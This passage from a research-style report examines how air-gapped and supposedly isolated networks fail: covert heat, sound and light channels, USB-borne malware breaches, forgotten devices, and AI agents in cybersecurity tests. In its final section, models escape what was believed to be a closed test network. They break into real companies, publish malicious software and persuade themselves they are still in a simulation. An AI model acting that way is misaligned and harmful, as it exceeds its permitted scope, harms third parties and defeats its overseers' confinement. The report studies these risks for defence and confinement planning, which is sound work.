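A receiver also has to pick up the signal. Many of the reported ranges are only a few metres, so controlling the space around a computer would rule out many receivers. The space needed depends on the medium and the receiver. Heat can carry a signal between two computers only within 40 centimetres, but according to Park and colleagues a thermal camera can detect temperature changes from more than ten metres away, and other researchers have sent data by sound over nearly 20 metres. Controlling 20 metres of space around a computer would be difficult in a busy office, though a dedicated facility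 may have the room.

The receiver could be a neighbouring computer or a phone that an employee carries in. Park and colleagues note that organisations with isolated networks typically ban personal laptops but allow phones if the camera and Wi-Fi are disabled. The receiver also needs a way to pass the data on. If it belongs to an innocent employee, the attacker must also compromise it and hope the employee keeps it in the right place for long enough.

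*TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025), a paper on another electromagnetic channel, says that earlier approaches typically need highly specialised receivers near the victim, which limits their practical impact. The paper presents its own technique as an improvement, so this limitation may be overstated, but it is consistent with the short distances in the 2023 survey.

In September 2026, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on a podcast that air-gapping computers might not be enough to stop AI models communicating with each other, citing academic work on neighbouring computers that signalled through temperature. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, replied that the channel works only between already infected machines no more than 40 centimetres apart, and carries one to eight bits an hour.

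Brown was worried about agents working together, and the channel is nearly useless for that. At eight bits an hour, a page of text would take about four months to send, though a twelve-character password would take only half a day. Two air-gapped computers that can signal each other are also still cut off from everything else, unless one of them has another connection. Dellinger concedes that current AI models might improve on a technique from 2015, but says this isn't happening now.

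### Who ran the tests

Much of this evidence comes from one laboratory. Of the 57 references in the 2023 survey, 25 list Guri, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, as an author, and most of the others concern network separation or eavesdropping in general. Most of the figures in the table therefore depend on one group's equipment, habits and choice of conditions, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

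Other groups have since found their own channels. Carrara's sound tests in Ottawa used ordinary laptops, desktops and mobile devices, first in a laboratory and then in real-world settings. The Shandong group tested fifteen video cables and monitors from nine manufacturers, under what *TrojPix* describes as realistic conditions. These results make it very unlikely that all such channels are artifacts of one laboratory's experiments. But finding a new channel in Shandong doesn't confirm the rate measured for an older one in Israel, which would require replicating the older experiment.

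Park and colleagues' survey collects the original experimenters' figures without checking them. They left recreating each method and measuring its practical speed and distance to future work. The survey also contains inconsistencies. For one light channel, the text gives a rate of up to 4,000 bits per second. At that rate, 256 bits would take less than a tenth of a second, but the summary table gives 10 to 100 seconds. Such figures are therefore only rough guides for planning a defence.

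### Why the best rate is not the typical one

An experimenter who wants to show that a channel exists needs only one success, and naturally chooses conditions that favour it. The resulting rate shows that a signal can get through, but it is usually much higher than an owner would see in a particular room on a working day. Park and colleagues write that actual performance is often considerably lower than the possible speeds and distances suggest, and that a transmission may take anything from a few minutes to several days.

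The choice of receiver alone can greatly change the data rate. The light channel that reached 4,000 bits per second with a dedicated sensor reached about 120 with a smartphone. Other programs running on the computer, noise in the room, or a person standing in the way can disturb the signal.

The sender also has to avoid attention. A normally steady light looks odd when it flickers, and a program that uses the processor heavily may slow the computer enough for its user to complain. Carrara therefore also estimated how much data could leak before someone monitoring the channel detected the leak. This estimate is more useful to the computer's owner than the channel's maximum speed, for much the same reason that Moskowitz and Kang wanted a limit on short messages as well as on capacity.

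### Use outside the laboratory

The experiments show that removing the network does not remove every channel. Several groups have demonstrated this with unmodified equipment and in several media, so the finding holds even though the exact data rates are weakly replicated. Even some of the modest rates are enough to send a password, which partly answers the objection that the remaining channels are too slow to matter. The channels' reliability in an ordinary building is much less certain.

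These experiments don't show that intruders use such channels. SC Media contrasts the Shandong technique with attacks on air-gapped systems seen in the wild, which often use USB drives. The lack of known cases is, on its own, weak evidence that intruders don't use heat or sound, because a signal that never touches a network leaves nothing in the network's logs. But intruders have little reason to use these channels if something simpler works. Someone who got code onto a computer with a USB drive may only need to wait for the same drive to carry data out.

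## Recorded breaches of air-gapped networks

The intruders known to have broken into real air-gapped networks used storage that somebody carried across, nearly always a USB drive. This method is much simpler than using heat or sound.

The main evidence comes from a study by the Slovak security company ESET (2021), which compared every malware framework (a set of malicious programs that work together) then known to target air-gapped networks. ESET counted 17 over about 15 years, including four that came to light in the first half of 2020. The study is now five years old, so later cases can help test whether its findings still hold.

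### What ESET counted

ESET's researchers worked mostly from published reports by more than ten organisations, and did some of their own analysis where details were unclear. According to *Jumping the air gap*, the abstract of a NorthSec talk on the study, ESET itself discovered and analysed three of the 17.

There was no agreed definition of air-gap malware. After debate, the researchers included only malware that gives an attacker a hidden, offline way to communicate with an air-gapped system, either in both directions or only outwards.

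This definition leaves out several ways an air gap can fail. It excludes an employee who copies secret files by hand, because no malware is involved. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) discusses such insiders as a threat to India's air-gapped defence networks. The definition also excludes a virus that arrives by accident and can't send data back, and malware intended only to cause damage.

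ESET found that all 17 frameworks used USB drives to cross the air gap, targeted Windows, and carried out some form of espionage. It found no actual or suspected use of a covert physical channel such as sound or heat.

These findings aren't equally informative. The espionage finding follows partly from the definition, which excluded malware that had no way to send information out. ESET also mentions sabotage in at least one case. The Windows finding may partly reflect where security companies look, since they find most malware on computers that run their products. But the definition doesn't favour USB drives. A framework that signalled by sound would have qualified, and ESET didn't find one.

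In most of the frameworks, the attacker first infected an internet-connected computer in the target organisation, often by email. That computer infected USB drives, an employee carried one to the isolated network, and stolen files came back the same way. In a few cases no internet-connected computer was involved, and ESET concluded that the attackers must have had somebody on site.

The air gap made the attackers' work harder. About half of the malware frameworks could only send information out, so their operators couldn't update them or change their tasks once they were inside. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. An intruder on a connected network can explore it and change plans within minutes, but these operators had to wait for somebody to move a drive.

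### Three breaches

In 2008, the Agent.BTZ malware got into US military networks, including classified ones kept separate from the internet. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, confirmed in 2010 that the breach began when someone put an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026) describes a routine errand to buy flash drives at a nearby stall, followed by fourteen months of embarrassment for the Pentagon.

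Analysts at the National Security Agency reportedly noticed the malware because it was trying to send signals out of a classified network. Lynn said it could deliver data to servers under foreign control, which does not establish that it did. The Pentagon banned USB drives that November and partly lifted the ban in early 2010. Some experts attribute Agent.BTZ to Turla, a group widely linked to Russia, but according to ESET others are not convinced.

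Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, and the usual explanation is that somebody brought Stuxnet in on a USB drive. A flaw in Windows allowed it to run without the user opening anything. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Stuxnet carried its instructions with it, so blocking every outward channel would not have protected the centrifuges. A Belarusian security company found it while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. By then it had spread far beyond Natanz.

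ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a third, more recent case. The spying group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. Both had isolated computers, which the group reached through USB drives, as in the earlier cases. ESET detected the group's tools at the embassy in 2019 and again in 2021, but the public did not hear about the 2019 attack until five years after it began. Help Net Security's *GoldenJackal APT group breaches air-gapped systems in Europe* reports that ESET identified that attack as GoldenJackal's by analysing the group's toolset.

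The group used a different toolset against each target. ESET considered it quite unusual for one group to deploy two such toolsets in five years, which suggests that crossing an air gap still takes more effort than most intruders can manage.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The newest espionage tools fit ESET's pattern. Zscaler's *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company discovered in December 2025 and attributed to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. The campaign's tools run on Windows, spy on the user, and use removable media to carry commands in and data out. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* adds that five of the six tools were previously undocumented. Zscaler showed what the tools can do but didn't name an air-gapped network that they had breached.

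GetUSB.info's *The Return of the USB Worm* (2026) covers another recent spying campaign that used USB drives. The campaign targeted a government organisation in Southeast Asia, though there is no sign that the organisation's computers were air-gapped.

A case in the Japanese army fits the pattern less well. In June 2026 Nikkei reported, from leaked internal documents, that infected USB drives had been in use on sensitive military networks for nearly a year. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) summarises the report, which described the drives as counterfeits delivered during earthquake relief in March 2024. According to *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (BenLurkin, 2026), a repost of a Newsweek article, six of eight drives carried the malware, and more than 50 computers had been connected to infected drives.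 Nearly half of those computers handled classified data. The army discovered the problem only in February 2025, when a soldier complained that a computer was slow.

The army's own findings, published on 15 September 2026, are milder. 三村 (2026) reports in *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* that a member of a regional headquarters had brought in the infected storage device against the rules. The headquarters nevertheless registered it as equipment, and staff used it from April 2024 without the required virus check, including on a system separated from the internet. The defence ministry described the malware as an old type that only copies itself. The ministry found no data theft, outside communication or spread to the connected systems, and it has not confirmed the link to China that Nikkei reported. The member did not know the device was infected, according to 埼玉新聞's *感染ＵＳＢ、陸自隊員が持ち込み*,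 and investigators could not establish where it came from.

If the ministry is right, this was an accident, not espionage, and would not have met ESET's definition. But the army was lucky in what the malware did. If the same drive had carried a more capable program, the missed check would still have let it through, and it would have stayed in use for the same ten months.

The finding about USB drives has held up well. The finding about espionage holds for targeted attacks, but probably not for every infection that crosses an air gap.

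### Seldom needed or seldom detected

The recorded cases may look so different from the laboratory work because intruders seldom need heat, light or sound to carry data, or because they use them without anybody noticing.

A USB drive is a better way to get data out of an air-gapped network than the channels demonstrated in laboratories. A 32-gigabyte drive carried out once a week moves an average of about 420,000 bits per second, and most of the laboratory channels are far slower. The fastest, the video-cable technique from 2026, is faster than the drive but needs a receiver within range, while an employee can carry a drive to the receiving computer. An attacker who got in by drive can also usually get data out the same way.

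The case for the second is that these attacks are hard to find. Security companies learn about new malware largely from reports that their products send back, and ESET points out that air-gapped computers don't send them. Several of the 17 frameworks it studied ran for many years before anyone exposed them. *Dangerous new GoSerpent malware is apparently on the hunt for government secrets* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that even a spying program with no known connection to air gaps went unnoticed for about five years.

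How the three breaches were discovered also suggests that quieter attacks could escape notice. Agent.BTZ was found because it tried to signal to the outside, Stuxnet because it spread to computers that weren't its targets, and GoldenJackal's tools because some of them ran where ESET's products could report back. Malware that stayed on one isolated computer and signalled by sound to a device in the next room would do none of these things. ESET found few attacks that relied on a person on site and never touched an internet-connected computer, which may be because such attacks are rare or because they are harder to find.

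The evidence for three of the 17 frameworks avoids most of this problem because it comes from Vault 7, a set of documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017 and attributed to the CIA. According to ESET, the documents describe the tools as operating between 2013 and 2016, but it has found no samples in the wild.

The leak supports both explanations. ESET had no samples of any of the three tools, which suggests that detection misses a lot. But all three used USB drives, and the ease of detecting USB malware can't explain that, because the tools came to light through a leak. A well-funded, skilled agency apparently found USB drives good enough. However, three tools from one agency are a small sample, and the leak may not include the agency's most secret methods.

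The first explanation seems stronger. Signalling by sound or heat still takes a program on the isolated computer, and often a second one at the receiving end, so somebody might have found the code even if nobody noticed the signal. ESET mentions alleged sightings of such attacks but knew of no peer-reviewed case that anyone had publicly analysed. It advises owners to deal first with the methods intruders have already used, and then with theoretical ones, which is sensible for most owners. An owner with extremely valuable secrets and well-controlled drives has more reason to worry about the theoretical methods, because intruders who can't use USB drives have a reason to try something else.

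### Why there is no failure rate

We can't estimate from these recorded breaches how likely an air gap is to fail, because nobody knows how many air-gapped networks exist or how many of them intruders have breached.

Known cases alone are not enough to estimate what share of air-gapped networks intruders have breached. Suppose 20 breached networks are publicly known and only one breach in ten is discovered, so that intruders have breached 200 networks in total. That would be one in five if the world has 1,000 air-gapped networks, but one in 500 if it has 100,000.

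ESET's 17 is also a count of tools, not of breached networks. One framework may have breached many networks, and a framework known only from leaked documents may have no publicly known victim. The victims are also not typical, because ESET attributes all the frameworks to advanced persistent threats. These are skilled, persistent groups, often sponsored by governments, that target embassies and armies rather than university laboratories.

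Trends are also hard to identify. SecurityWeek took the four frameworks that came to light in 2020 as proof that attackers were becoming more interested in isolated systems, but researchers may have been looking harder.

Events in Japan show how important it is to check USB drives for malware. After news of the army's malware incident, the government began preparing a survey of local authorities, according to *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (Nakanishi, 2026). Mie Prefecture checked all 12,357 USB drives used in its offices and found malware on 47, according to *三重県、USBメモリ1万2,357個の調査を完了 マルウェア 47個を確認、私物USB 3,789個は全廃* (三村, 2026). Without the army incident, those 47 drives would probably have stayed in use.

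Mie's survey is unusual because it also counted clean drives, and it found malware on about one drive in 260. If an isolated network accepted 100 different drives a year from a similar stock without checking them, the chance that at least one was infected would be about 32%. That is not the chance of a successful attack, since most such infections might do nothing. 林 (2026), in *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知 陸自の報道受け1万個超を一斉調査*, reports that the malware in Mie was all old and inactive and had caused no damage. The infection rate may also be lower for an isolated network, if it has better drives or stricter staff than these ordinary offices.

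### Why the drives stay

An owner could stop all of these attacks by removing the USB ports. ESET calls physically removing or disabling them the "ultimate protection", but accepts that some organisations can't do this on every machine.

Isolated computers still need security fixes, new data and repairs, and their results are of little use if nobody can take them out. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* explains that without a network, the only way to move data in or out is to connect a physical device. The Japanese army allows portable storage to bring outside data into its closed network when necessary, as it might be after an earthquake, when many people need data quickly. *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (LampLighter, 2026) reposts a column from The Register that describes pilots using infected drives to plan missions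 in Afghanistan. The column also describes people carrying data between machines on CDs, which a ban on USB drives alone would not have stopped.

Once the owner removes the network cable, a USB drive becomes the main way in and out of an air-gapped network, so it is a little misleading to call it a peripheral channel. In the recorded breaches, intruders mostly used this channel, which their targets had kept because they needed it, rather than a forgotten link.

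The breaches are strong evidence that an air gap with working USB ports is only a partial disconnection. They are weaker evidence about agents, because people designed this malware to cross air gaps on USB drives and, in most cases, remained in control of it from outside. The breaches don't show whether an agent with some other task would try to do the same.

Both Japanese organisations still use drives but have tightened the rules. Mie got rid of 3,789 privately owned drives, nearly a third of the total, and planned to keep a register of the rest from October 2026. The army will record where each drive came from and check it for malware before every use. It already required a virus check, but nobody carried it out, so the new rules will help only if somebody enforces them.

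## Connected devices and forgotten links in networks thought to be protected

Organisations infected through USB drives generally knew they had USB ports, but intruders have also used devices and links that the owner had overlooked, while firewalls, passwords or security software protected the obvious routes in. Most of these networks were connected to the internet, so the cases don't show an air gap failing. They do show how owners decide what to protect, and an owner who is cutting links has to make much the same decisions.

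### Devices missing from the records

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates spacecraft including Mars rovers, protected its network of more than 26,000 computers with several firewalls. Its rules allowed only devices that staff had registered in a central database and the IT office had approved. In April 2018, JPL discovered an intruder who had been in the network for about ten months. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019), the intruder got in by targeting an unauthorised Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a credit card. The intruder reached two of JPL's three main networks and took about 500 megabytes of data, including export-controlled information about a Mars mission.

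The inspectors also checked 13 JPL systems against the register of externally accessible applications and found that four had no proper entry. One administrator admitted that he did not regularly enter new devices in the central database, because its update function sometimes failed and he later forgot. Eight of the 11 administrators kept their own spreadsheets and copied the details into the database from time to time. The inspectors didn't choose the 13 systems at random, so the result can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole network, but it suggests that the Raspberry Pi was not an isolated lapse.

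JPL also had poor control over a main interface it knew about, the gateway through which outside partners connected. The gateway did not restrict partners to the systems they had permission to use, and the intruder used a partner's account. JPL staff had left 5,406 security problems unresolved on systems they had on record, counting only the security plans that covered the 13 systems in the sample. A complete inventory might have kept the Raspberry Pi off the network, but the intruder would still have had the partner's account.

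NASA's Johnson Space Center, which handles crewed missions, disconnected from the JPL gateway in May 2018 because it feared that the intruder could cross it and send malicious signals to spacecraft. It did not reconnect until November. In March 2019 it was still not using all of the communications data it normally received through JPL, because its staff doubted that the data was reliable. They had also discovered that the two centres lacked the security agreement that should have documented their connection. They told the inspectors that an up-to-date agreement would have let them see which of their systems and data the link exposed. JPL later moved the gateway to a part of its network with proper internal barriers and added monitoring to its firewalls.

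Intruders can also get in through ordinary office devices. Microsoft's *Corporate IoT* (2019) reports that in April 2019 the company's researchers found that a group it then called Strontium had entered corporate networks through an internet phone, an office printer and a video decoder. Strontium is a Russian state group, also known as Fancy Bear and APT28. Two of the devices still had the manufacturer's default password, and the third had missed its latest security update.

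Microsoft explained that IT departments mostly don't know such devices are on the network. Whoever installed the printer probably thought of it as office equipment, not as a computer that needed a new password. Microsoft caught the intrusions early and couldn't determine what the group was after, so the harm is unknown. It advised customers to approve and catalogue every such device, put the devices on a separate network if possible, and watch for odd behaviour, such as a printer browsing the company's internal websites.

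### Devices that cannot run security software

An organisation may know about a device and still be unable to protect it in the usual way. S-RM's *Camera off* (2025) describes a ransomware attack that the security consultancy investigated. The victim's computers ran software that detects and blocks malicious programs, and it quarantined the file when the Akira ransomware gang tried to put its ransomware on a server. The gang then ran the ransomware from a webcam on the same network and encrypted files across the organisation.

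The webcam was in effect a small computer with several critical security flaws. It had so little storage that S-RM doubted any such protective software would have fitted on it. Nobody was monitoring its traffic, so the security team missed an increase that might have alerted them. S-RM recommends keeping such devices on a separate network that can't reach servers or staff computers, updating them, monitoring their traffic, and switching them off when they aren't needed.

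The gang entered through a remote-access service, which is a main interface, and copied data out before trying to encrypt anything. They used the webcam only to get round a control inside the network. This makes the case more relevant to confining an agent, because an agent starts on the inside. Security software on the agent's own computer can't stop a camera elsewhere on the network from running a program.

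Putting the camera on a separate network would have helped even if the camera stayed insecure. The same is true of many printers and factory controllers, which may be too simple or too old to secure directly. An owner can still limit what such a device can reach, but only after someone notices it is there.

### Links that depend on somebody else

Some overlooked links run through equipment that the owner doesn't control. In early 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, the group behind the printer intrusions wanted Ukraine-related data from an organisation in Washington, D.C. The security company Volexity investigated (TechTarget, 2024). The organisation's internet-facing services required a password and a second proof of identity, but its Wi-Fi required only the password.

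The group was thousands of kilometres away, but it could use a Wi-Fi password by first breaking into organisations in buildings near the target and connecting from there. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, the group looked for neighbours' computers that had both a wired and a wireless connection. SecurityWeek reports that Volexity found evidence of a third compromised organisation within Wi-Fi range of the other two.

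Volexity attributed the oversight to organisations putting a lot of effort into securing internet-facing services without taking the same care with Wi-Fi. That priority was reasonable if only someone nearby could use the Wi-Fi. The victim could have required a second proof of identity for Wi-Fi too, but it could not secure its neighbours' computers. Short range is also one of the main protections against the heat and sound channels that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories, but this case shows that a distant intruder may be able to use a machine already within range.

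A Polish combined heat and power plant was similarly exposed by another site's security. The attackers entered at a wind farm, crossed a mobile connection to a controller, and from there reached the plant's control network, according to Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*. *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, traces activity on an industrial network to the controller, which had a built-in mobile modem. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treated its water, according to Zscaler's *Rethinking OT Boundaries*.

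This was a transitive path, so the plant was only as well protected as the wind farm. Netresec attributes the attackers' access to a lack of barriers between the operator's remote sites. Zscaler, which sells network security, says that industrial operators have historically trusted private mobile networks as "walled-off" from the internet. A private network keeps strangers from connecting directly, but every site on it is a possible way into the others.

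The investigators had few logs, and the controller was so badly damaged that their laboratory recovered no data from it, so they had to test hypotheses about what had happened. CERT Polska cites the case as a reason for operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. A plant that treated a stopped turbine as a mechanical fault would repair the turbine and leave the mobile link unchanged.

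The US Environmental Protection Agency warned in 2026 that attackers were targeting controllers at water utilities. Fierce Network relays a report that some US operators disconnected their mobile-linked controllers, at least temporarily, and kept the water running by hand. That may be manageable for a while, but the utility then needs staff at equipment it used to run remotely.

### A link that an intruder added

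A network can also gain a link after its owner has checked it. *UNC2891* (2025), by the cybercrime investigation company Group-IB, describes an Indonesian bank where someone had connected a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, to the same network switch as a cash machine. The Raspberry Pi had a mobile modem, so the intruders could reach the bank's internal network without passing through its firewalls.

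The device first tried to connect to other machines in February 2024. The bank's own security team eventually found it, and Group-IB joined the investigation in July. The intruders wanted to use the server that handles cash-machine transactions to approve fraudulent withdrawals. Group-IB reports that the bank and its investigators stopped them before they could do so.

Removing the Raspberry Pi was not enough to shut the intruders out, because by then they also had access through the bank's mail server, which had its own direct connection to the internet. They could reach almost every server in the data centre because one of the machines they controlled monitored the rest.

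The bank had never owned this device, and an inventory that was accurate in January 2024 would have been wrong by early February. The bank had overlooked a network socket where a stranger could plug something in. Group-IB advises banks to secure such sockets physically, but a cash machine's socket is harder to guard than a server room because cash machines have to be where the public can use them.

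### How common such links are

These incidents cannot show how often forgotten devices let intruders in, because investigators tend to publish unusual cases rather than ordinary break-ins through remote-access services. S-RM included the webcam among several "novel techniques", Group-IB called the device in the bank unprecedented, and CERT Polska noted that attacks launched from a controller are not typical. The Akira gang accounted for 15% of the incidents S-RM handled in 2024, but S-RM does not give the share in which any intruder used a camera or similar device.

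However, many such cases may go undetected, as with breaches of air-gapped networks. If the device an intruder used keeps no records, an investigator may find the damage but never identify the device.

Surveys of industrial networks give a better idea of how many outside connections exist, including those nobody has misused. Dragos, a US company that sells monitoring software and security services to industrial operators, publishes the most regular figures, based on what it finds when clients hire it to assess, test or repair their networks. Its newest figures, for 2025, are in *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*, and its *Just Released* gives comparable ones for 2022. WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, has reported Dragos' findings for that industry.

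| What Dragos found | Year | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Outside connections to the industrial network, from equipment makers, office networks or the internet | 2022 | 53% of engagements |
| Undocumented or uncontrolled outside connections at water and wastewater utilities | 2022 | 83% of clients |
| Systems facing the internet | 2025 | 53% of reports |
| Elevated findings about remote access | 2025 | 49% of reports |
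| Poor separation between parts of the network | 2022 | 50% of engagements |
| Poor separation between office and industrial networks | 2025 | 81% of reports |

The two 53% figures count different things, so they are not good evidence that nothing has changed. A plant linked to its own office network could be included in the 2022 figure without having any internet-facing system. The water figure comes closest to measuring forgotten links, though it also includes connections that the utility had documented but failed to control.

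Dragos's figures come from clients that chose to hire a security company, not from a random sample of industrial sites. Some hired it because something had already gone wrong, which would make the figures too high for industry as a whole. Others may have hired it because they take security unusually seriously, which would make the figures too low. Dragos also benefits commercially when operators worry about their networks. That doesn't make its findings wrong, but the company decides what counts as a finding.

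The figures also vary widely from year to year. Every water client had poor separation between networks in 2021, and WaterISAC reports a 75% improvement in 2022. Utilities rarely rebuild their networks that quickly, so part of the change is probably due to the group of clients being small or different. Dragos had earlier reported a 37% increase in external connections across all industries for 2021. A single year's percentage is therefore weak evidence of a trend, such as the apparent rise in poor separation from 50% to 81%.

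Dragos has more consistently found that operators can't see what is on their networks. It reported that 80% of its customers lacked visibility across their industrial networks in 2022, down from 86% the year before. Its *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) puts the share of networks with visibility at 30%, which would leave 70% without it. Even if this improvement is real, most of these operators could not check a claim that their network was isolated. In its 2025 work, Dragos found that fewer than 5% could identify which of their equipment was obsolete or no longer supported.

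Counting devices from the outside avoids the bias of data drawn only from organizations that hired a security firm. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) counted nearly 20 million industrial devices visible on the public internet, after a 332% increase in exposed devices and services. The company, which sells firewalls and other security products, produced the study with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape*, building management systems were strongly represented, so many of the devices may control heating or doors in places that nobody claimed were isolated.

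As with the recorded air-gap breaches, there is no known total to compare this count with. The count also misses links that can't be seen from the public internet. It might not have included the private mobile network in Poland, although it could have included the entry point at the wind farm.

None of these figures measures the share of supposedly isolated networks that turn out to have an outside connection. ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, comes closest. It says assessments often show that most assumed air gaps aren't real, but it gives no numbers. In Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*, a Palo Alto Networks executive complains of "the persistent assumption of isolation" among operators. These are experienced people describing what they see in their work, and Dragos's figures make their view plausible, but they have mostly seen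 networks that somebody had a reason to inspect.

### Looking for links in a bus

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, looked for such links before anyone had used one against it. In 2025 it took two electric buses into a mine at Sandvika and examined what they could connect to. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL. The mine was an isolated environment, presumably because rock blocks mobile signals.

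Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* sets out two worries, that the cameras might send pictures out and that an outsider might interfere with the bus. The cameras had no internet connection, which Bus-News confirms was true of both vehicles. The Dutch bus couldn't receive software updates remotely, so Ruter took little further interest in it.

The Chinese bus had a Romanian SIM card, and through the mobile network its manufacturer, Yutong, could reach the system that controls the battery and power supply. Yutong used this access for updates and diagnostics, but Ruter concluded that the company could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. An operator worried only about spying might have disconnected the cameras, which weren't online, and left the SIM card in place.

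Fortune (2025) reported that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. Yutong disputes this in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, saying that it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the control of the vehicle. The first point is a promise about how Yutong will use the link, and even a sincere promise doesn't limit what the link allows. The second contradicts Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply. Ruter's account seems more reliable because Ruter examined the bus and had to decide what to do about it, but neither side has published enough to settle the matter.

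The link would be a concern even if Yutong never misused it. Ruter's experts also found security flaws in a Chinese software-update platform whose customers include Yutong. Before the provider fixed them, an intruder might have been able to misuse the platform without Yutong's knowledge.

Ruter kept the SIM card and remote updates. The bus was easy to isolate when necessary because its systems were not closely integrated and only one connection led to its critical functions. Ruter is adding firewalls to keep control local, and a delay on incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they reach the bus. It will also set stricter security requirements when it buys buses. This is still partial disconnection, but Ruter identified the bus's connections before choosing what to leave open, and it can monitor the link that remains.

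The test covered only two vehicles. Another model may have a second modem, and a software update could change what the existing modem can reach. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure, so it will probably have to repeat the search with each new model. It may not find a single convenient link to guard.

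## AI agents whose networks were believed closed or read-only

The people who test AI agents have also been wrong about what their networks allowed. In 2026, agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI acted on the public internet in ways their developers thought they had ruled out. Unlike the malware in the recorded air-gap breaches, these agents were not designed to cross a gap, so the incidents are better evidence of what an agent does with a channel that nobody has pointed out to it.

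### A network that should have been closed

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computers before releasing them. A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic got some of these exercises from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests. According to the instructions, Anthropic's model, Claude, was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment had left the internet connection open, and neither company knew.

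Anthropic discovered its incidents only when it searched past records. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case in which its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and in August it found a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents took place in seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

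| Model | Runs | Effects outside | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this run in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Entered one company's systems, copied credentials and user data, deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
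| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's systems | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar incident in Irregular's environment, in which one of its models broke into a real website whose address matched the name of its fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. One partner's mistake had opened the same channel for two developers, so using several models or laboratories gave no extra protection.

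Mythos 5 entered the security company without targeting it. Mythos 5 had put its software on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and the company routinely installs new packages from there to check them for malware. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

These incidents are weak evidence that closing the main interfaces is not enough, because an internet connection is a main interface and here it was open, though somebody believed it was closed. They do help answer the objection that an agent might not use an open channel unless a person directs it there. The models were told to attack something and given no limit on where they could look, but they were also told that the internet was out of reach. They found the connection anyway, and used it when they had trouble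 reaching the flag by the intended route.

### How the models explained away the evidence

Telling the models that they were isolated seems to have made things worse. If an owner wrongly believes a sandbox is closed and tells the agent so, the agent has a reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise and less reason to be careful. Anthropic thought Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said it was online, and probably would not have gone online at all if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

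In July, Anthropic gave this considerable weight. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the testing setup was more to blame than the models' behaviour. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped without prompting, while the oldest had not.

By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when doing so could cause harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

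The new view rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from particular points in the records, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did little to change Mythos 5's actions, although the model acknowledged possible harm more readily. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Early in the original run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the run's history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

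In July's account, the newest model, an internal research model, stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the experiments, it usually continued the attack, so its stopping in July's account may have been luck. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real and treated it as a permitted target. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

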